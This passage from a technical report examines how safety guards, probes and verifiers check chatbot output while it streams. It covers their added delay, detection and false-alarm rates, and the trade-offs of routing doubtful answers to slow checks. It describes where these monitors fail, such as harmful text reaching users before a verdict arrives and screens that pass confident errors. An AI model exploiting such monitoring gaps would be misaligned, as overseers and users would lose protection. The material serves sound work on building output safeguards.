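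| Schedule | Added time, 20 to 160 tokens per second | Added time, 320 tokens per second | First visible text, 80 tokens per second | Last text, 80 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back the whole answer | 36 ms | 36 ms | 2.04 s | 2.04 s |
| Pause after each chunk | 576 ms | 576 ms | 0.16 s | 2.58 s |
| Check while the next chunk is written | 36 ms | 102.5 ms reported, 107.25 ms by the formula | 0.16 s | 2.04 s |

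The guard keeps up until the model writes about 278 tokens per second (10 / 0.036). At 320 tokens per second, a chunk takes 31.25 milliseconds, so every check except the last runs over by 4.75 milliseconds. The formula gives 15 × 4.75 + 36 = 107.25 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues report 102.5 and seem to have counted 14 overruns instead of 15. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

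Checking in chunks saves more time on longer answers. In the earlier example of a 1,250-token answer that takes 20.7 seconds to write, the first ten tokens would appear after about 2.2 seconds. Pausing for 125 checks would add 4.5 seconds, while running them as the model writes would still add only 36 milliseconds.

Yu and colleagues calculated these times from stored answers and average speeds rather than measuring them on a live system. They also assumed that the guard doesn't slow the chatbot down, which is realistic if the guard runs on a separate chip.

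The chunks are short partly because the program splits text at commas as well as at the ends of sentences. This gets text to the user sooner but gives the guard less text to check at a time. With "Yes, if your doctor has agreed", the user would see "Yes," before the condition. The program also splits at decimal points, so it would break "take 2.5 mg" after "2.".

### Cheaper checkers

Some guards are fast enough to check every token. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, timed seven guards with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters on Nvidia's H100 chips. The guards took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per verdict. Llama3-8B takes 9.8 milliseconds to write a token on the same kind of chip, and Llama3-70B takes 99.2 milliseconds on two of them. If a system shows text immediately instead of holding it for the check, the number of further tokens that a user sees before a verdict takes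 effect is roughly

max(0, r/g − 1), with r/g rounded up to a whole number

Here r is the guard's time per verdict and g is the chatbot's time per token. The result is zero for every pair of guard and chatbot that Kavumba and colleagues timed. With a 36-millisecond check and Llama3-8B, the result would be three tokens. These times are averages, and the largest guard needs 97% of the time Llama3-8B takes to write a token, so some of its verdicts would probably arrive late.

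On a laptop, the chatbot and the guard often have to share a chip. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) compares three designs for this case, using the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the chatbot. The first is a separate guard of the same size, which has its own parameters and must process all the text again.

The second is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model produces these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. However, nobody trained the model to make its activations useful for spotting harm.

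The third design, ToRA, shares most of the chatbot's parameters. In Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, ToRA runs the first 14 once and the rest along two paths. One path chooses the next token as usual, and the other uses slightly adjusted parameters to judge the text. When a model writes for one person, the chip spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory, which leaves computing capacity unused. ToRA fetches each shared parameter once and uses it for both paths. The adjustments affect only the judging path, so they do not change the answer.

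The table gives results for the three designs after the researchers set each one's cut-off to flag at most 5% of a set of safe answers.

| Design | Added time per token | Extra memory | Harmful answers detected | Safe answers flagged in a new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (SingProbe) | 1.6% | 6 MiB | 71.8% | 4.8% |
| Shared parameters (ToRA) | 3.5% | 9 MiB | 83.6% | 8.3% |
| Separate guard (Qwen3Guard-Stream) | 85.9% | 2,049 MiB | 84.7% | 8.6% |

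ToRA detects nearly as many harmful answers as the separate guard with a small fraction of the overhead. Its advantage over the probe is less clear because it also flagged more safe answers in the new set. At a stricter cut-off, ToRA detected 59.5% of harmful answers and flagged 1.8% of the new safe ones. A straight line between its two results gives a detection rate of about 71%, almost the same as the probe's, when it flags 4.8% of safe answers. The real curve probably lies above the line, so ToRA may still be better, but by less than the 11.8 points in the table. The estimate is rough because the harmful and safe answers come from different datasets.

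ToRA's small slowdown also depends on having a single user. Zibakhsh and colleagues estimate that the second path increases calculation by 41%. A server that answers many people at once has less spare capacity, so ToRA would probably slow it down more. The researchers tested accuracy only on the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used stored answers on one type of chip. In a timing test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, ToRA again added about 3% to the time.

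A separate guard also adds much less delay when it is far smaller than the chatbot. One of Kavumba and colleagues' guards, with 1 billion parameters, takes 3.2 milliseconds per verdict. If it alternated with Llama3-70B on the same chips, it would add about 3% to the time per token. A small separate guard is therefore a reasonable choice for a large chatbot, and it doesn't need access to the chatbot's activations.

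In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate classifier that chooses four layers of activations to read at each token. The system holds back every token until the check has passed. With Qwen3-8B as the chatbot, checking raised the time for a 1,024-token answer from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds, which is 12.4%, or 2.33 milliseconds per token. The first token appeared after 127 milliseconds instead of 104. The system did not check and write at the same time, so better engineering might reduce the delay.

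Users can still see harmful text even when a guard checks every token before release. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the chatbot wrote a list of taunts about someone's weight. The guard first flagged the answer at token 105, after the system had released four of the taunts.

### Many verdicts on one answer

Each additional check is another chance for a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless partial answers and its mistakes were independent, it would stop 15% of harmless answers checked in 16 chunks (1 − 0.99¹⁶) and 72% of those checked in 125. Real mistakes are not independent, since each partial answer repeats nearly all of the previous one, so the actual increase is smaller. Yu and colleagues count a harmless answer as a false alarm if their guard flags it at any point. By that strict measure, the guard stopped 7.41% of harmless answers, averaged over five test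 sets. It caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences.

A guard that does well on finished answers may still raise many false alarms during the writing. Wei and colleagues showed this by training two versions of their guard with different labels. The simpler method labels every token of a harmful answer as harmful, including innocent opening words that also begin many harmless answers. The better method starts with those labels and then revises them in each round of training:

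new label = β + (1 − β) × c

Here c is the share of the total rise in risk that had occurred by that token, according to the guard's scores in the previous round. The weight β falls from 1 to 0 over five rounds. If β is 0.25 and a tenth of the rise has occurred by a given token, that token's label is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1, or about 0.33. As β falls, early words gradually lose their harmful label.

The two versions performed about equally well on finished answers. When a flag at any token could stop the answer, the first version stopped 137 of 467 safe answers and the second stopped 38. The second version missed more harmful answers, 31 of 533 compared with 10, but this is a small increase next to 99 fewer false alarms.

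The other studies also found that guards need training on unfinished text. ToRA's detection rate rose from 19.9% to 83.5% when its training included labels at 128 points within each answer. After training on partial answers, Yu and colleagues' guard caught 89% of harmful answers within two sentences on one test set, up from 61%.

A simple way to reduce false alarms is to stop the answer only after two flags in a row. This filters out isolated mistakes but delays the alarm by at least one token, and it helps less when a misleading phrase causes several flags in a row. Kavumba and colleagues combine this rule with a guard that estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. To label each partial answer for training, they had four models write four continuations each, then averaged a judge's scores for all 16. Their 8-billion-parameter guard missed 4.9% of harmful answers, while a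 Qwen guard of the same size missed 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of harmless answers designed to look suspicious, so the better detection did not come from flagging more readily.

A second, slower check can also review the first check's alarms. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, give the example of a guard that stops at the word "overdose" in advice on preventing overdoses. In their system, a flag triggers another check that predicts what the rest of the answer will cover and reasons about whether it is unsafe. The system stops the answer only if both checks find it unsafe. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, the share of harmless answers stopped, averaged across four sets of sensitive questions, fell from 28.37% to 7.20%. Ordinary questions would presumably cause fewer false alarms even without the second check.

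The second check runs while the chatbot keeps writing, and Wang and colleagues found that total time hardly increased. But the second check's reasoning can be up to 1,024 tokens long. Until it finishes, the system must either hold back the new text, which makes the user wait, or show text that the first check has already flagged.

### From harmful content to false statements

Most of this timing arithmetic also applies to factual checks, because it depends only on how long a check takes. The detection rates don't carry over as well, because a guard can often detect a threat or an insult from the words alone, while "approved in 1954" and "approved in 1955" look equally plausible. To tell them apart, a checker needs to have the correct date already, look it up or detect signs of uncertainty in the model.

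Obeso and colleagues looked for such a sign in the model's activations. Their simplest probe multiplies each activation in one layer near the end of the model by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

In this formula, h is the list of activations at a token, w and b are learned, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe is trained on answers in which Claude used web search to label names, dates, citations and similar details as supported or invented. A human checker agreed with 84% of Claude's labels in a sample of 50.

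On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, this probe reached an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.87, meaning it scores a randomly chosen invented detail higher than a randomly chosen supported one 87% of the time. A version of semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers, reached 0.71. The probe needs no repeated answers, so it can score each detail as it appears.

Some results suggest that the probe detects more than invented names. On a set of long medical answers that it was not trained on, it scored 0.87, while semantic entropy scored 0.60. It also scored 0.86 at separating right from wrong solutions to mathematics problems. But for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

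Adding adjustable parameters to the model, as ToRA does, raised the AUC to 0.90. Obeso and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's writing, because the adjustments in their design also affect it. On Llama-3.1-8B, a moderate penalty left the writing almost unchanged and still gave an AUC of 0.89. ToRA's separate judging path might avoid this trade-off, but Zibakhsh and colleagues trained it only on harmful content.

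A developer who can't read a chatbot's activations can run its text through another model and probe that one instead. Across five models, a probe's AUC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when it scored another model's answers. But the second model has to process every token, so this takes about as much compute as running a separate guard model.

### False alarms in factual answers

An AUC of 0.90 is still too low to stop long answers automatically. At a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of supported details, the best probe catches 72% of the invented ones. In an answer with 27 supported details and three invented ones, it would flag about two of the invented details and nearly three of the supported ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

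If a checker wrongly flags 10% of true details and its mistakes are independent, a system that stops at the first flag would finish an answer whose 30 details are all true only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Marking suspicious details is therefore more useful than stopping the answer.

Obeso and colleagues tested automatic stopping on short factual questions. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions, and fewer than 30% of its answers were right. When the probe's score for any token crossed the cut-off, the system replaced the answer with "I don't know", which made the remaining answers more accurate. But reducing false answers by a useful amount also removed about half of the right ones. The researchers concluded that the method wasn't ready for practical use.

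The flag may also come too late to keep an error from the reader. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the last digits, so the probe has little to detect before they appear. A system that shows each token immediately would show the wrong year along with the flag. Holding back each sentence until it is complete would solve this and leave time to remove the detail.

### False statements without an invented detail

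Many serious mistakes combine real things in the wrong way. For example, the false claim "Ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin" names two real medicines. Claude sometimes marked whole phrases when it couldn't trace an error to a single name, so the probes may catch some of these mistakes, but Obeso and colleagues did not design them to do so. They also did not train the probes to detect when an answer contradicts a document the user has supplied.

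Like a model that checks itself, a probe can use only what the model has learned. If the training text repeatedly gave the wrong date for a drug's approval, the activations may look the same as they do for a correct date. A probe also can't flag a warning that the answer leaves out, because there is no token to score.

Searching current medical guidelines could catch some of these errors, but checking while the model writes would no longer hide the delay. Suppose each search takes one second and the system checks one 10-token chunk at a time. At 80 tokens per second, the model would write the 160-token answer in two seconds, and checking would add 15 × 0.875 + 1 ≈ 14.1 seconds.

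## How can slow checks be used when people are waiting?

A web search takes about a second, and a verifier that writes out its reasoning can take more than a minute. Unlike the millisecond checks on harmful content, these checks can't finish while the model writes its next sentence, so the user has to wait. Developers can shorten the wait by running some steps at the same time, or by using slow checks only on answers that seem to need them.

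### A time budget for one answer

Suppose a medical chatbot searches for guidance, reasons for 4,000 tokens and writes an eight-sentence answer of 320 tokens. A verifier then compares each sentence with the guidance. The model writes 80 tokens per second.

| Step | Time | What it needs first | What can run alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1.5 s | The question | The start of the reasoning |
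| Written reasoning | 50 s | The question | The search, and checks on claims already in the reasoning |
| Answer | 4 s | The reasoning | Checks on its earlier sentences |
| Check | 6 s | One finished sentence | The rest of the answer |

These steps take 61.5 seconds when run one after another. Two steps can overlap if neither depends on the other's result, so the shortest possible wait is the total time of the slowest chain of steps that must run in order. Searching while the model reasons saves 1.5 seconds, but the model then writes its first 120 tokens without the guidance.

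The model writes a sentence in 0.5 seconds, and the verifier takes 0.75 seconds to check one. For an eight-sentence answer, a verifier that starts after the first sentence and checks them in order finishes 6.5 seconds after the writing began, compared with 10 seconds if it waits for the whole answer. Eight copies of the verifier running at once would finish after 4.75 seconds, using the same amount of computation but more chips. Most of the remaining wait is the model's reasoning, and cutting 1,000 tokens of it would save 12.5 seconds, more than removing the check would.

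*VeriRouter* (2026) measured how much time can be saved by running a check while the model writes its reply. The check is a cryptographic proof about which model a service selected. It doesn't test whether the answer is right, but the timing problem is the same. Without the proof, a reply took 28.68 seconds on average. Producing the proof while the model wrote added 4.08 seconds, because 84% of the proving time overlapped with the writing. Producing it afterwards would have added about 25 seconds. Less of the proving time overlapped when replies were short.

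### Sampling in parallel

Best-of-N and majority vote need many answers to one question. Writing 16 answers one after another, at 20 seconds each, would take more than five minutes. If the system writes them all at once, the wait depends on the slowest answer (*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, 2025). Larger groups are more likely to include a slow answer. If one answer in 20 takes over a minute, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 56% (1 − 0.95¹⁶), and with 64 answers it is 96%.

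Writing answers in parallel doesn't have to reduce accuracy. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three models scored higher on the 2025 AIME by taking a majority vote among parallel answers than by building each new attempt on earlier ones.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested verifiers on the individual steps of difficult mathematical arguments. Giving a verifier more tokens to think improved its judgements considerably, while collecting many quick verdicts in parallel from the model gpt-oss-20B had little effect. This is probably because the verifier has to follow the steps in order, which means that more chips won't speed up some slow checks.

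A system can also avoid waiting for the slowest samples. The method in *Don't Overthink it* (2025) starts k samples and stops the rest once the first m finish thinking. Voting among the first three gave a better trade-off than voting among all k, which suggests that the longest reasoning was often not worth waiting for.

### Stopping once answers agree

A system that takes the majority answer from 16 samples can stop once nine agree, because the other seven can't change the result. Stopping sooner saves more time but risks a different answer.

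Older stopping rules draw one sample at a time and use the answers so far to decide whether to draw another. *MARS* (2026) explains that this saves computation but doesn't shorten the wait when all the samples start together. Its own method extracts the current answer from each unfinished sample at regular checkpoints and can stop them all midway. *ParaTempo* (2026) weights each interim answer by a confidence score and stops once the leading answer has enough support. Its tests ran 16 samples of up to 16,384 tokens each. At 80 tokens per second, a full-length sample takes 205 seconds, so stopping early could save a lot of time. But both methods would also stop early on questions where the model makes the same mistake every time.

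A verifier can use more than agreement between answers. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a small verifier to read the model's activations for all the sampled answers together. It estimates each answer's chance of being right, taking into account what the other samples concluded. They trained it on solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 64 solutions for each of 224 problems.

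On 134 problems from the AMC12, an American school competition, the new verifier chose a correct solution from 64 finished ones 58.7% of the time. The best alternative, a step verifier with 7 billion parameters, did so 55.2% of the time. The difference is only about five problems, but the new verifier also improved accuracy with three other answering models.

To stop early, the program monitors each solution for the word "Wait". When it appears, the program prompts the model for an interim answer from that sample, and the verifier scores it alongside the interim answers from the other samples. If any score exceeds a cut-off, the system stops every sample and returns that answer. One overconfident score can end the search on a wrong answer, so calibration matters more here than in ordinary ranking. On AIME problems, the new verifier's estimates had about half the average squared error of those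 from a simple probe that scored each answer separately.

The table gives average times in seconds on one Nvidia A6000, a workstation chip, when the system never stops early. The totals include the time spent writing and comparing the interim answers.

| Samples | Writing the reasoning | Checking, new verifier | Checking, 7-billion step verifier | Total, new verifier | Total, step verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
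| 4 | 52.8 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 55.0 | 62.0 |
| 16 | 62.4 | 2.3 | 29.6 | 66.8 | 94.1 |
| 64 | 131.6 | 23.2 | 118.5 | 158.9 | 254.2 |

Writing 16 times as many samples took only 2.5 times as long. With early stopping, the new verifier matched the best accuracy of the other verifiers on the MATH benchmark in about half their time. That is still long for a chat, though a commercial server would be faster than one workstation chip. Kim and colleagues tested only mathematics, and clear gains began at 16 samples.

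A slower check did worse than a faster one in this study. Kim and colleagues also had a language model judge 16 finished solutions by reasoning about which was best, which took about 130 seconds. The new verifier scored 16 finished solutions in 0.006 seconds and chose better on all five benchmarks. On AIME, it chose a right answer 46.2% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the judge. However, the judge was the same small model that wrote the solutions, and a stronger judge might well have chosen better than the verifier.

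### Sending only doubtful answers to the slow check

Suppose an answer takes 4 seconds and a slow check takes 6. A quick screen, which takes almost no time, releases the answers that look safe and sends the other 15% to the slow check. The average wait is

4 + 0.15 × 6 = 4.9 seconds

so the slow check seems to add only 0.9 seconds. But nobody waits 4.9 seconds. Most people wait 4, and 15% wait 10. Those 15% probably asked the harder questions, and they may ask hard questions often. A developer who reports only the average hides this delay. A limit that 99% of requests must meet, like the one in MLCommons' speed test, would reveal it.

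Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, worked out when to use the slow check. The screen gives each answer a score w, and they assume that a share w of the answers with that score is right. If one slow check costs 1 unit, a wrong answer released costs a and a right answer rejected costs b, the best choice is the cheapest of three options:

release: a × (1 − w)

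reject: b × w

slow check: 1

With a = 10 and b = 4, the system should release answers that score above 0.90, reject those below 0.25 and check the rest. A screen saves the most time when its scores are usually close to 0 or 1. If it gave every answer 0.7, the system would have to check everything.

Real scores are often badly calibrated, so the researchers' algorithm adjusts the two cut-offs as it runs. It also sends a small random share of the screen's confident decisions to the slow check, because errors among them would otherwise go undetected. If it audits 5% of released answers, each error it finds represents about 20 errors among all released answers, and the algorithm adjusts the cut-off accordingly.

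Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on Sudoku, with a check on each digit the model proposed.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Slow checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Slow check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Selective, strict error target (1%) | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Selective, looser error target (10%) | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Quick screen only | 33.6% | 0 |

The strict version kept nearly all of the accuracy with 46% fewer slow checks. The saving was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, with 60% accuracy at 2 checks per problem compared with 63.5% at 2.8. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) reports that selective checks on reasoning steps beat best-of-N and majority vote on MATH while using 44% fewer verifier calls.

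These figures are numbers of checks. The time saved depends on whether the checks can run at the same time, and in Sudoku they can't, because each digit depends on the ones before it. At 6 seconds per check, 2.87 checks would take about 17 seconds and 5.32 would take about 32.

### When the screen misses confident errors

Suppose 150 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The screen sends 150 answers to the slow check, and 90 of these are wrong. The slow check catches 90% of those errors, or 81. Users see the nine it misses and the 60 that the screen didn't send to it, for a total of 69 wrong answers. If the slow check had run on all 1,000 answers, users would have seen 15 wrong ones.

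share of errors caught = share of errors sent on × share of those that the slow check catches

The screen flags 60% of the errors and the slow check catches 90% of those, so together they catch 54%. A perfect slow check would raise that only to 60%, so the developer should improve the screen first. The 60 errors that the screen misses reach users with high confidence and no extra delay, so users have no sign that anything is wrong.

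In a severe case from *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026), two small Qwen models screened GPT-4o-mini's answers to MATH problems and gave even the wrong ones an average score of about 0.83. With the smaller model as the only screen, the algorithm from Kiyani and colleagues accepted 77% of wrong answers, against a target of 20%, even though it sent 27% of all answers to the slow check. The algorithm's guarantee includes a margin that shrinks only as the system collects more verdicts, and 400 problems were apparently too few to make it small.

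Their remedy is to choose between several screens. For each one, the system tracks

loss = λ × (score − verdict)² + (1 − λ) × cost

The slow check supplies the verdict, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. λ sets how much accuracy matters compared with cost. With λ at 0.5, a screen that has a cost of 0.1 and scores a wrong answer at 0.83 has a loss of 0.39. A screen that has a cost of 0.2 and scores the same answer at 0.30 has a loss of 0.145, so it is the better choice despite its higher cost. On MATH, the system chose the lower-cost screen 55% of the time for easy problems and 19% of the time for hard ones.

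With this method, the share of wrong answers accepted fell to 16%, and final accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 67.8% and 69.8% for the two screens used alone. Across four sets of questions, including trivia, 15% to 25% of answers went to the slow check. Switching screens may not explain all of the improvement, because the new method also considered how many of the model's other answers to the same question agreed. This requires five answers per question, so a chatbot that would otherwise write one must generate four more. The evaluation also used assigned values for the resources each step required instead of measuring how long it took.

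A screen can fail more completely when questions are too hard for it. *Trust but Verify* reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects, the signal that normally marks reliable answers disappeared or even reversed for some weaker pairs of models. A developer can look for this failure with random audits, which can run after the user has received the answer and so add no delay.

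### Checking at fixed intervals

Another way to catch confident errors is to check on a schedule. A method called CARDS pauses the model when it becomes uncertain about its next words, and a reward model then scores the new text. But if the model confidently invents a citation, it may write a whole paragraph before the next check. *STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) instead checks every 15 or 30 tokens, however confident the model is, and has it rewrite any piece that fails.

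Checking after a fixed number of tokens also suits servers that answer many people at once, because all the answers pause together. If they paused at different points, the whole group would have to wait for the longest piece before the reward model could run. In a test with 64 requests on one chip, the system produced a total of 210 tokens per second without checks, 185 with a check every 15 tokens and 120.5 with CARDS. At those rates, 64 answers of 256 tokens would take 78, 89 and 136 seconds. A failed check discarded 15 tokens on average, compared with 45 for CARDS.

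The effect on quality is less clear. Quamar and colleagues conclude that STARS matches CARDS, and in one comparison the two were within half a point. But in their main test, GPT-4o rated STARS's answers at least as good as ordinary ones 60.2% of the time for a Llama model and 64.5% for a Mistral model, compared with 64.5% and 69.8% for CARDS. With 300 prompts, these differences could be due to chance. The reward model scored answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers did not count factual errors, so the experiment supports the claim about speed better than the claim about confident mistakes.

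Fixed intervals suit quick checks better than web searches, which take far longer than writing 15 tokens.

### Checking during hidden reasoning

A slow verifier can work while a model is still reasoning, before the user sees anything. Suppose the model reasons for 50 seconds and, after 20, writes that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. A program copies the claim to the verifier, which searches for guidance and responds 6 seconds later. The program adds the result to the reasoning, and the model has 24 seconds left to revise it. The check doesn't lengthen the wait, and a false alarm does less harm than it would later, because the model can reconsider the claim before anyone reads it.

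Some of this work is wasted because a model may explore ideas that it later drops. The final answer may also contain claims that never appeared in the reasoning. A quick comparison at the end can find these claims, and only they would need a new slow check.

Other methods shorten the reasoning time. In *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* (2025), a small model drafts several reasoning steps ahead while a larger one works on the same steps in parallel. A verifier decides which drafted steps to keep. Drafting and verifying overlap, which reduces the total time, but the verifier compares the drafted steps with the larger model's reasoning, not with the facts.

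*Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that lets a single model think and write its answer at the same time, pausing the writing whenever the thinking isn't far enough along. With Qwen3-32B on mathematics problems, the method reduced the delay and kept most of the accuracy gained from reasoning. However, the shorter delay leaves less time to run checks without making the user wait longer.

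### Showing the answer first and correcting it later

The system could also show every answer after 4 seconds and finish the slow check at 10. Nobody waits longer, but a wrong answer stays on the screen for at least 6 seconds. An answer of 320 tokens has about 240 words, which takes a minute to read at 240 words per minute. Most readers would still be near the beginning when a correction arrived, but they may already have read the "yes" or "no", which often comes first.

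A chatbot can show the background first and hold back its advice until the check has passed, which is safer than showing the advice immediately and correcting it later. For example, it could explain how warfarin works while the verifier checks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with it. Later correction suits a film recommendation better than a drug dose, and it doesn't work if a program acts on the answer immediately, for instance by sending an order to a pharmacy.

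Holding back the whole answer means it appears all at once, which can make readers judge it more harshly. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer almost instantly instead of having the model write a new one. Visitors saw 265 texts both ways. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Visitors were also 7 percentage points more likely to call the instant version incorrect.

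An answer that a system releases all at once after a check might therefore seem less trustworthy than an unchecked one. Unlike such an answer, the replays arrived within about a second, often while the other answer was still appearing, which made the penalty larger. A developer could test whether showing the checked text at reading speed helps.

### How long people will wait

Speech leaves the least time. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) gives a budget for a voice system:

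time to first sound = detecting that the user has stopped + transcription + the model's first text + starting the synthetic voice + playback delay

If a developer wants speech to begin within 1.5 seconds and the other parts take 0.8, the model has 0.7 seconds left, not enough for even a one-second search.

*HEART* (2026) sets an even tighter target of about 0.5 seconds for the model's first text. That figure is an assumption based on telephone standards and the gaps of about 0.2 seconds between human speakers. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had people in virtual reality talk to characters that replied after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. The experience became worse above 4 seconds. A thinking gesture with a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see" made long delays seem shorter, but a loading icon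 with a sound had no significant effect. A voice system could use such a phrase to cover a short search, but a 6-second check would still be too long.

People accept longer waits for text. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing and advice, with the first text appearing after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay didn't change how many prompts people sent. On a seven-point scale, they rated the answers slightly less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11), and their trust ratings didn't differ. But the participants were paid and had tasks to finish, so the study can't show when ordinary users would give up.

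Chen and colleagues measured how often visitors to compar:IA asked a second question when answers were slow. Busy servers there sometimes delayed answers for reasons unrelated to the question. Across 324,029 conversations, 23% of visitors asked a second question. The researchers sorted the conversations into ten equal groups by how slow the answers were for their length. Among the fastest eight groups, with typical waits of 10 to 40 seconds, the share of visitors who asked a second question differed by less than half a percentage point. In the ninth group, with a typical wait of 55 seconds, the share was 0.9 points lower than in the fastest group. In the slowest group, with a typical wait of 111 seconds, it was 3.6 points lower. The waits are measured to the end of the answer, and visitors could read much of the text before then.

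Chen and colleagues also examined 4.4 million ChatGPT replies and found no such safe range. The typical reply took 6 seconds, and most of the drop in further messages came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth. In both cases, some people may have stopped writing because they had what they needed.

| Setting | Limit or finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, first text from the model | 0.5 s | Assumed from human conversation |
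| Voice in virtual reality | Worse above 4 s | Measured at three delays |
| Computer use in general | 1 s to keep a train of thought, 10 s to keep attention | Rules of thumb, according to Tan and colleagues |
| Web search on phones | Tolerance drops sharply at 7–10 s | Measured for search, not for chatbots |
| Chat, first text | Same behaviour at 2, 9 and 20 s | Measured with paid participants |
| Chat, complete answer | Clear drop in follow-up questions only in the slowest fifth | Measured on one comparison site |

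The phone figure comes from earlier research described in *Wait for It* (2026). That research also found that people were about four times less patient at desktop computers. Developers should be careful about applying limits from search or speech to written answers.

In the example with the quick screen, the 10-second wait would be too long for speech but probably acceptable in a written chat, especially if text starts to appear earlier. None of these studies covers research tasks, where a system might work for many minutes while the user does something else. People will probably wait longer for a report than for a quick answer, but these experiments don't show how much longer.
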